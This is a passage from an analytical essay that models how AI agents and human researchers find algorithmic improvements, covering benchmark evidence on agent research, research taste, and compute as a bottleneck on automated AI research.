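| 2.6 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 9.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 18.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Agents do much better than people on a small budget, but people catch up at about 9.2 units and are far ahead on a large budget. Doubling the budget from 9.2 units helps people a great deal and agents hardly at all, so although one agent can match one person, two agents achieve much less than two people.

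The model also predicts that each generation of agents produces a jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. People would have needed 8.1 units of effort to reduce the stock to 0.44, so using agents for the first 2.6 units saves 5.5 units. People then resume, and each unit of their work still removes about 10% of what remains. If a new AI model raises the agents' reach to 80%, another 2.4 units of agent effort cut the stock from 0.44 to 0.22, after which spending on people is again better.

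The jump disappears as a separate event only when agents can reach everything that people can. As $s$ approaches 1, $\bar{x}_A$ grows without limit, so switching back never makes sense.

### Testing the predictions

We can test the model by checking whether agents' gains flatten out while people's continue. Pointing out that agents' finds are shallow doesn't test it, because the model defines a low apple as an improvement that agents can find.

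RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks, showed roughly this pattern. Agents did better than the experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. The result is now out of date as a measure of what agents can do. It also only weakly supports the model, because Cunningham and Shetty already knew the result and the benchmark's comparison of spending left out the cost of experiments.

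METR (2026) included that cost in a later test on the nanoGPT speedrun. It calls the break-even budget the "expenditure horizon". To estimate what human progress costs, METR asked two leading contestants about six of their records, which took about 142 hours and produced gains totalling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. After also using a language model to estimate the effort behind other records, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

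METR then had six models try to improve the contest's 78th record, spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that remained when METR retested their code. The other four broke even with people at $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, but the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of that gain came from changes worth accepting.

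The flattening fits the apple-picking model, but the newer agents did not clearly run out of improvements. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars, while the model predicts that each doubling should eventually add almost nothing. The difference matters little for deciding when to switch to people, since a gain that costs twice as much each time soon stops being worth the money. It matters more for a company with a very large budget, which could keep getting some improvement from agents long after the model predicts almost none.

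Prime Intellect's experiment without internet access ran for longer. The table shows how many training steps each model removed from the 3,290-step starting recipe in its best run.

| Model | Removed in first day | Removed afterwards | Average per later day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 284 in 7.7 days | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 125 in 1.9 days | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 195 in 2.6 days | 75 |
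| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 in 5.1 days | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 in 2.0 days | 81 |

All five models slowed down, though Opus 4.8 slowed only a little. Some of the apparent slowdown probably comes from how the runs were chosen. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that was ahead after a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the chosen run had probably been lucky on its first day and improved faster than the model usually does.

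Newer AI models also seem to get further, consistent with the model's assumption. Opus 5 removed 370 steps in 2.9 days, while Opus 4.8 removed 272 in 3.0 days with the same software. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues found that new generations improved mainly by doing more tasks and doing them more reliably, rather than by using less computing power on tasks that older models could already do (cited in METR, 2026).

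### How large is the jump?

Cunningham and Shetty give two inconsistent estimates of the improvements that agents could find in March 2026. Near the start of their essay, they say these improvements were worth about a week of professional work, but later they say about a month. Both figures are rough estimates from scattered evidence. METR's June progress report (2026) is compatible with either, since it says that agents complete software projects worth days or weeks of expert work where progress is easy to verify.

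METR's best break-even budget, $3,300, would pay for only about 22 hours of human work. That figure depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the break-even budget for Opus 4.8 would be $120. If it cost $10,000, the budget would be $14,400, enough to pay for more than two weeks of full-time human work.

The starting point, the 78th record, also matters because it already included some improvements by agents, and the model predicts that this would leave less for other agents to find. METR had earlier tried starting from the 12th record, before agents had contributed, but Opus 4.7 remembered improvements from later records and applied them. It is therefore hard to find a starting point that agents haven't already worked on and whose later improvements they don't know.

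### One-time jumps and lasting acceleration

Most models of automated research assume either that AI makes each researcher more productive or that it supplies more researchers of human ability. Under either assumption, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, better AI saves a fixed amount. The 5.5 units saved in the example make a budget of 10 units go 1.55 times as far, but a budget of 100 units only 1.055 times as far. A lasting doubling of productivity would make either budget go twice as far.

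These can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If a new model arrives after every 10 units of spending and saves another 5.5 units, progress will look about 50% faster for as long as models keep improving. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because new models and the software around them arrive so often. The difference would become obvious only if the releases stopped.

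Public data on algorithms show neither pattern. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked seven long-running efforts, including the nanoGPT speedrun, a similar speed contest on CIFAR-10 images, and the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear acceleration by August 2026. Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and its contributors credited a language model in only one change to its main code. On CIFAR-10, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not unusually large for that contest.

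This is decent evidence against a large, lasting acceleration in those public efforts, but it reveals little about small jumps. Nobody would notice a 1.5% gain in the speedrun's history, because contestants have cut the time by 57% since January 2025. Some of the seven series also change too rarely to be informative. The record in a text-compression contest, for example, has not changed since October 2023. METR adds that AI companies may be making discoveries faster and keeping them secret.

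Reports of security flaws have accelerated sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. Of those 36, AI was credited with 15, of which 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Agents may be clearing a backlog of easy flaws, in which case disclosures should fall once they have found most of them, but it is too soon to know.

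General measures of AI capability also don't settle whether agents run out of improvements they can find. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four such measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. So AI progress can speed up because of a new kind of model, even if agents didn't do the research behind it.

### When finds raise the agents' reach

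Improvements to AI differ from most apples because they can make the next robot taller. Cunningham and Shetty add this to a second version of their model, which they describe as a proof of concept. Arrange all improvements by how hard they are for agents, and let $z_t$ be the height that generation $t$ can reach. Agents find everything below that height, people find some of what lies above it, and the next generation's reach is

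$$z_{t+1}=c\,\max(0,\;a_t-\bar a)$$

where $a_t$ is the total found so far, $\bar a$ is the amount needed before agents are useful at all, and $c$ is the extra reach gained from each further find.

Now suppose agents' reach rises slightly, by $\Delta$, and people find nothing. If $f(z)$ is the density of improvements at height $z$, agents find about $f(z)\Delta$ more of them, which raises the next generation's reach by $c\,f(z)\Delta$. Progress sustains itself if this is larger than the original rise:

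$$c\,f(z)>1$$

With $c=2$ and $f(z)=0.6$, a rise of 0.01 leads to a rise of 0.012, then one of 0.0144. With $f(z)=0.4$, the same initial rise leads to rises of 0.008 and then 0.0064, and all the rises, including the first, add up to 0.05.

The condition depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' reach, not on the size of the whole stock. Agents could stall at a height where improvements are sparse, even if a huge number lie above it. People could help them past it, because improvements found by people also count towards $a_t$. Agents could also improve themselves very quickly for a few generations and then stop.

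Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has relatively few easy-to-find improvements because tests of new ideas are slow and expensive. They expect more in areas where tests are cheap, such as prompts and the software around a model. This is a guess, and nobody has measured $c$ or $f(z)$ for AI research.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, people and agents search at random, so finding one improvement doesn't help them find the next. Real researchers focus on promising areas. If agents did this well, they would take less time to find all the improvements they can, but would not necessarily find more in total.

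The model also treats progress as depending only on thinking, with no limit on computing power for experiments. In METR's runs, experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but the figure suggests that experiments can make up most of a unit of agent effort.

The most important omission may be the new work that human discoveries create for agents. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, the agents had reached only about 3,040 steps before they adopted the contestants' newer methods. They had run short of ways to improve the old methods, and the newer ones gave them more to work on.

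If this is typical, agents could cause a lasting acceleration without ever finding the harder improvements themselves. If every 1% gain by people let agents find another 0.5%, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast for as long as people kept making discoveries, even without better models. But it would still slow down whenever human progress slowed.

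## Can smarter researchers reach ideas that many ordinary ones cannot?

In the apple-picking model, adding more agents never lets them reach a higher branch. Most models of economic growth instead imply that enough ordinary researchers can always replace an excellent one. If so, many copies of a mediocre AI model could eventually find almost any algorithm. Otherwise, some algorithms will stay undiscovered until someone builds a better researcher.

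### How many ordinary researchers equal an excellent one?

Suppose an excellent researcher makes progress $q$ times as fast as an ordinary one, and we want to know whether some number $N$ of ordinary researchers could keep up. The fishing-out equation describes research effort with a single number, so the excellent researcher simply counts as $q$ people, and $N=q$. Allowing for duplicated work, which the exponent $\lambda$ measures, raises that number:

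$$N^{\lambda}=q \quad\Rightarrow\quad N=q^{1/\lambda}$$

With $q=10$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a hundred ordinary researchers equal the excellent one. But some finite number is always enough, however large $q$ is.

The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds the implication implausible.

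The example is persuasive, though a little unfair to the students, because some of them would become good researchers within a few years. Copies of a trained AI model are more like students who never improve, so the objection applies better to them.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. AI systems can do a share $\alpha$ of them, and only people can do the rest. With $L$ human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

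$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise output to at most 5.9 times what the people would produce alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times.

Adding researchers therefore helps a lot in this model, but only up to a limit that depends on their ability. The limit exists because the model draws a sharp line between tasks that AI can and can't do. Tadepalli concedes that his model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task, which he finds easier to accept than treating them that way for research as a whole. If "propose a new architecture" is one task, and AI can do it badly, then in the model enough bad proposals are still worth as much as one good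 one.

### Speed, choice and reach

A better researcher might work faster, choose better experiments, or form ideas that others can't form at all. Adding more ordinary researchers makes up for some of these advantages much more than for others.

Speed is the easiest advantage to replace with more researchers. Two people working at half speed do about as much as one at full speed, except where each step has to wait for the last. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" mostly by speed and numbers. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best programmer. The definition does not cover coming up with ideas or deciding which to pursue.

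Those decisions depend on research taste, which *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines broadly as the intuition and judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions. *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes how much researchers experiment, how much they learn from each experiment, and how well they explore. Learning more from each experiment and exploring better both reduce the number of experiments needed for a discovery, so taste in this sense includes interpreting results as well as choosing what to try.

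Reach is harder to define, because it is easy to confuse an idea that ordinary researchers cannot find with one they are very unlikely to find. Adding more researchers helps only in the second case. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding an idea in a year, 693 of them working independently have an even chance that at least one will find it.

Ordinary differences in skill can lead to very small probabilities of success. Suppose an idea needs six correct choices, and an ordinary researcher gets each one right 10% of the time, while an excellent one does so 50% of the time. If nobody can tell whether a choice was right until all six are in place, the ordinary researcher succeeds once in a million attempts and the excellent one once in 64, so it takes more than 15,000 ordinary researchers to match the excellent one. But if researchers can test each choice separately and share the results,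 the ordinary ones need about 60 attempts in total and the excellent one 12, so five ordinary researchers can match the excellent one.

Researchers' ability should therefore matter most for ideas that show no benefit until they are nearly complete. Many ordinary researchers should do much better where partial progress is visible, as it is when people and agents cut seconds from a training run.

These calculations assume that researchers fail independently. That assumption suits people, who have had different educations, better than copies of a model, which have all had the same training. If the model never considers some approach, running more copies may hardly help. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to parallel work and to diversity through specialisation. They consider it an open question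 how much groups of identical models can gain in the same way.

### When ability saves tests

How much good choices help depends on whether results follow a pattern. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, the economist Tom Cunningham imagines all possible designs as a landscape that researchers can see only at the points they have tested. He distinguishes three cases.

On a random landscape, researchers can't use the result at one point to predict the result at any other. They need only remember what people have already tried, so AI "won't help at all" and progress depends on the number of tests. Kortum's model of random draws works like this. Cunningham points out that it oddly implies a caveman was as likely as a software engineer to invent the Transformer.

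On a rugged landscape, nearby designs perform similarly, but the performance of distant designs is unrelated. Suppose a setting of 2 gives a loss of 3.0 and a setting of 6 gives 3.4. The best estimate for a setting of 3 is then 3.1, because 3 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 6. Since such estimates are easy to calculate, greater intelligence still adds little.

On a regular landscape, a deeper structure connects distant points, so results in one place help predict results far away. A better researcher can use this structure to save a great many tests. Cunningham gives protein folding as one example and also puts the optimisation of algorithms in this class.

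As in Jones's model of recipes, 20 optional components allow about a million versions of a training method. If each component has the same effect whatever else is present, testing the method with no components and then with each one alone identifies the best version in 21 tests instead of a million. If each version's performance is random and unrelated to the others', the only way to guarantee finding the best is to test them all.

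Real training methods lie somewhere in between. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from a Transformer's components overlap, so testing them one at a time would mislead a researcher who didn't understand the overlap.

There is some direct evidence that the results of machine learning experiments are predictable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of them. It measured each error relative to the typical change between earlier experiments in the same project. Using the previous experiment's score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring meant that the average error could not fall below 0.211. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

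The landscape is therefore not random, but it could still be merely rugged, because the models also saw the earlier scores from each project and could extrapolate from similar experiments. Simply predicting the best score so far lowered the error to 0.561. But newer models predicted better than older ones, which suggests the landscape has structure that takes some ability to use.

### AI as a ranking of combinations

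*Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models this idea mathematically. It treats discovery as a search through combinations of known elements, with drug molecules as a leading example. In the model, an AI system predicts each combination's chance of success, and scientists test the most promising ones first.

Suppose there are $M$ untested combinations, of which $G$ would work. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the combination ranked in place $r$ succeeds with probability

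$$p_r=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{M-G}{G}\,e^{\,b(r-G-1)}}$$

where $b$ measures the quality of the predictions. If $b=0$, every combination has the same chance, $G/M$, and the search is random. As $b$ grows, the probability approaches 1 for the top $G$ combinations and 0 for nearly all the others. They chose this curve for convenience, and real rankings need not follow it.

If only one idea in 1,000 is good, a researcher who tests them in random order needs about 500 tests on average to find it. A ranking that reliably places the good idea in the top 20 reduces the average to about 10.

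Forty-eight researchers without the ranking could find the idea just as quickly by dividing up the list and testing in parallel, but they would still need about 500 tests in total. In this case, ordinary researchers can replace one who has excellent taste if they can run nearly 50 times as many experiments.

A better ranking of ideas can also make a search worthwhile. Suppose each test costs 1% of what a successful idea is worth. Testing an idea picked at random isn't worth it, because it succeeds 0.1% of the time. But if each of the 20 top-ranked ideas has a 5% chance of success, the expected return on each test is five times its cost, so all 20 are worth testing.

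The predictions improve with data on past successes and failures. AI agents may have an advantage because they can record every failed experiment, while people have little incentive to publish theirs. But such data are scarcest in areas that nobody has explored. Agrawal and colleagues argue that experiments in those areas are less likely to succeed but have a high social value because they improve later predictions. Agents that always test the highest-ranked candidates could therefore become very efficient in familiar areas without ever reaching the most unusual algorithms.

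### What human science shows

Scientific output is extremely unequal. Alfred Lotka (1926) found in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* that the number of scientists who published $n$ papers was roughly proportional to $1/n^2$. For every 100 authors with one paper, there was about one with ten.

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper depends on about eight factors that multiply, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting with revisions. Someone who is 50% better at each would be about 26 times as productive ($1.5^8$). Modest differences in ability can therefore produce huge differences in output, though several of Shockley's factors have little to do with intelligence.

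Scientists' output also depends on their resources and position. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career scientists in the Netherlands who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed one. Their review scores were nearly identical, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding. Some of the inequality in output must come from such advantages.

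Even if differences in ability caused all of the inequality in scientists' output, that inequality would show only that $q$ can be large. A scientist who writes 50 papers might still be replaceable by 50 scientists who write one each.

Independent discovery is more relevant. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that discoveries become more or less inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts, which fits the idea of the adjacent possible.

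In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) found that 30 other scientists had between them independently made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. Some of these scientists, such as Helmholtz, were also geniuses, while others were merely talented. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many other scientists, which suggests that $N$ is finite for a lot of important science.

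This evidence has a strong selection bias. A list of shared discoveries can't include ideas that only one person was able to reach, let alone ideas that nobody reached. Most cases also show only that one excellent researcher can replace another. For example, Newton and Leibniz both discovered calculus, but neither was an ordinary mathematician.

Researchers can often make the same discoveries and still miss many ideas. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. Two people would reach for the same apple about 184 times, and nobody would reach for about 368 of the apples. The numbers of apples chosen by two, three and four people roughly matched Merton's data on shared discoveries. If discovery works this way, science misses many ideas that its researchers could have found, and more researchers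 of the same ability would find them.

Another way to measure a star scientist's contribution is to see what happens without them. In *Superstar Extinction*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The drop depended more on how close the co-authors' research topics were to the star's than on whether they worked nearby, which suggests that they lost a source of ideas and not just access to a laboratory.

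A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected their fields. Collaborators published less in the star's field afterwards, but outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. The researchers suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership.

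So stars helped close colleagues with their ideas, but may have kept other people out because of their position. Fields can evidently recover from losing an excellent scientist, but we don't know whether the newcomers found what the star would have found. The newcomers were also trained scientists, so we can learn little from the deaths about what a crowd of much less able researchers could do.

### How forecasters put a number on research taste

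The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, models research taste as a multiplier on the value of experiments. AI 2027 put the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about 3x. In a later model, the group uses about 3.7x for a researcher three standard deviations above the median, and assumes that taste grows exponentially with further standard deviations, at least near the human range.

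An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would then choose experiments $3.7^3$, or about 50, times as well as the median researcher, before applying the model's limits on taste. No living person is close to that far above the median, so we can't check the figure against human data. Within the human range, the main evidence for the exponential form is a survey with 12 respondents. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

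In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tried to replace those guesses with a measurement. They gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight machine learning problems, with 40 GPU-hours for experiments in each run. The participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so differences in programming skill should have had little effect. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a model's taste by how much less compute it needed than the best expert attempt did to reach the same score.

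Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster trend applies to real AI research, it would change forecasts substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into one forecaster's version of the AI Futures model, the share of simulations in which improving taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%.

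That extrapolation assumes a lot. The tasks needed only one GPU and gave quick, reliable scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, four tasks were too few to establish the drop statistically, and the scoring method had not been hidden from the experts. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants measured how much identical runs varied before trusting small gains, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

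The multiplier is also a poor measure of reach, because it compares researchers only at a score both have attained and so doesn't measure how far a model goes beyond the experts. The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, and that growth didn't accelerate. Models' speed at finding what experts can find seems to be improving much faster than their ability to go further. Part of this difference may come from how the two are measured, since a small improvement in score can save many hours when the expert's progress has nearly stopped.

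Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model classify 540 of the submissions. It found none with a component that was new to the literature. But the experts' submissions contained no new components either, so these tasks don't show whether people can reach ideas that the models can't.

Other tests of taste give mixed results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments based on recent language-processing papers. A separate agent then tried to run all of them, and AI judges assessed the results. The models' first choices were the most valuable more often than random picks would have been, but they were not clearly better than the experiments the models had written down first. A model with good taste might well write its best idea first, so this is not strong evidence against the models' taste.

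*PrimeScientist* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from choosing carefully which plan to pursue. On one set of AI research problems, its system scored 0.77 with about half as many attempts as a rival system that scored 0.70. When the researchers changed only how the system chose plans, the original method still did best. Better choices can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, even when the system is no better at carrying them out.

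### Can a system trained on human work go beyond it?

The argument so far assumes that more capable AI systems would have greater reach, but Genewein and colleagues discuss a reason to doubt this, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already written down. They may become extremely good at combining those concepts without being able to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Their advantage over people would then consist of speed and memory.

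Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern AI model on as much text as they use today, but the text included no scientific knowledge from Newton onward. The model would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on, and they think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity.

It seems right that the model could not have derived general relativity, but no human could have gone there straight from Newton's *Principia* either. Physicists spent the more than two centuries in between developing new mathematics and running experiments. Inventing calculus would be a fairer test, because it was the next step and Newton and Leibniz each managed it independently, but nobody has run that test.

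The barrier may also be less serious for AI algorithms than for physics. Genewein and colleagues argue that new concepts need checking against physical reality, which takes time. An automated researcher can test a training method on a computer and get data that no human wrote. The search by Oh and colleagues used such data to find a new reinforcement-learning rule, but the search system hadn't learned from human text, so the result doesn't show that a language model could do the same.

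Recent mathematics gives some evidence about language models. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among several striking results. If such results hold up, AI systems can find proofs that many very able people had failed to find. But people had already posed these problems and defined the terms used in them, so a system could solve them without crossing the barrier.

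Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems might get far beyond human ability even if no single system can. This would work for discoveries that take an enormous amount of searching with existing concepts, and most of the undiscovered algorithms that matter over the next few years may be of this kind. But when an idea needs a concept that no single system can form, their suggestion depends on the assumption that a group can form it.

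## How far does computing power for experiments limit the rate?

Even an excellent researcher has to train models to find out which ideas work. If AI agents produce many more ideas while the supply of chips stays fixed, many good ideas could go untested for a long time. How much this would slow discovery depends on how well extra thought can substitute for experiments.

### Why some tests have to be large

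No theory can reliably predict how well a training method will work from its description, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. They can do much of this with small models, but small tests mislead when the gain from a method changes with scale, as it did for DeepMind's better balance between parameters and data. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

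Laboratories can save compute by testing most ideas at small scale and only a few at large scale. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, each with a ten-thousandth of the compute of its biggest training run, then the best 50 with a hundredth each and the best three with a fifth each. The three rounds use 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 times the compute of the biggest run, so the last three tests use half the total. If agents supplied ten times as many ideas, the first round would use as much compute as the biggest run, and the total would rise by 75% even if no more ideas reached the later rounds.

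### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the training runs that directly produced its released models, and most of that tenth probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which would cost around $400 million at values near the middle of those ranges.

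The pattern also holds at two much smaller Chinese companies, according to estimates that Denain and Wu (2026) made from stock-market filings in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. A company that follows the leaders can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, because it is only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

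OpenAI spent only part of that 90% of its research compute on testing ideas. The figure also includes generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. It is a share of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably lower. Still, OpenAI spent several times as much on preparation as on the final product, so it evidently finds it hard to know in advance what will work.

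AI agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a July product announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning models writing code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but we don't know how large it is now.

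Total computing power is also growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some of that compute will serve customers, but OpenAI can probably run many more agents without cutting its experiments. Agents and experiments would compete much more for compute if the number of agents multiplied within months, because chip supply couldn't grow that quickly.

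### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If labour and compute have equal weights, research effort is

$$R=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $L$ is research labour, including AI agents, $E$ is experiment compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. At $\sigma=1$ the formula becomes $R=L^{0.5}E^{0.5}$. At $\sigma=0.5$ it simplifies to

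$$R=\frac{2}{1/L+1/E}$$

If $L$ and $E$ both start at 1 and only labour grows, then with $\sigma=0.5$, ten times the labour raises effort to $2/(0.1+1)\approx1.8$. However much labour grows, $1/L$ stays above zero, so effort stays below 2.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
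| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the limit is very sensitive to its value. Tom Davidson's blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses values close to those in the second row. With these values, unlimited superintelligent AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, even though the formula treats compute as a bottleneck.

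The weights on labour and computing power also matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies spend efficiently, that share implies that 1% more labour would raise research effort by about a third of 1%. With a weight of one third and $\sigma=1$, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply effort by 10, compared with 31.6 for a weight of one half.

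This $\sigma$ differs from the one in Tadepalli's model, which measures substitution between research tasks. His model leaves out experiment compute, and he says it can't be used to determine when a shortage of that compute would stop an acceleration.

The table also assumes that the laboratory can't move chips between agents and experiments. Suppose it can, and it starts with half its research chips on each. If its agents then become ten times as efficient, the best split depends on $\sigma$:

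$$\frac{\text{chips for agents}}{\text{chips for experiments}}=10^{\,\sigma-1}$$

At $\sigma=1$ the laboratory should keep splitting its chips evenly between agents and experiments. At $\sigma=0.5$ it now has plenty of labour and too few experiments, so it should cut the agents' share to 24%. Effort then rises by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 if the split stays even. At $\sigma=2$ it should raise the agents' share to 91%.

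OpenAI's 100-fold increase does not show that $\sigma$ is high, because the same increase would occur at any $\sigma$ if agents had only just become good enough to be worth running. The trend would be more informative once agents do most of the work and continue to improve.

### Two answers from the same four companies

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company's ratio of research to training compute was 1:3 in every year, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

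Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute, then

$$\ln\frac{E}{L}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. When compute halves in price relative to staff, a company with $\sigma=1$ doubles its compute per employee and keeps the same division of spending. A company that can easily replace people with compute buys much more.

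Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much of it that the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves, so the two look like good substitutes.

The second version of the model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If a laboratory's largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a test at a tenth of full size also takes a hundred times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as

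$$N=x\,\frac{E}{T}$$

where $T$ is training compute and $x$ measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, $x=1{,}000$.

Training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive, and their price rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. In this version, the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

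Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods.

| Data or method | $\sigma$ with raw compute | $\sigma$ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

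The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which slightly overstates the similarity for the first version. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out values below 1, and with the changed compute prices the estimate itself is slightly below 1.

The second version has a more basic problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then $E/T$ and the number of near-frontier experiments never change. The estimate of $\sigma$ then depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices after accounting for training compute, and those numbers include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

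They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet it changed dramatically. This is only weak evidence for the second version, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute was bound to account for most of the variation.

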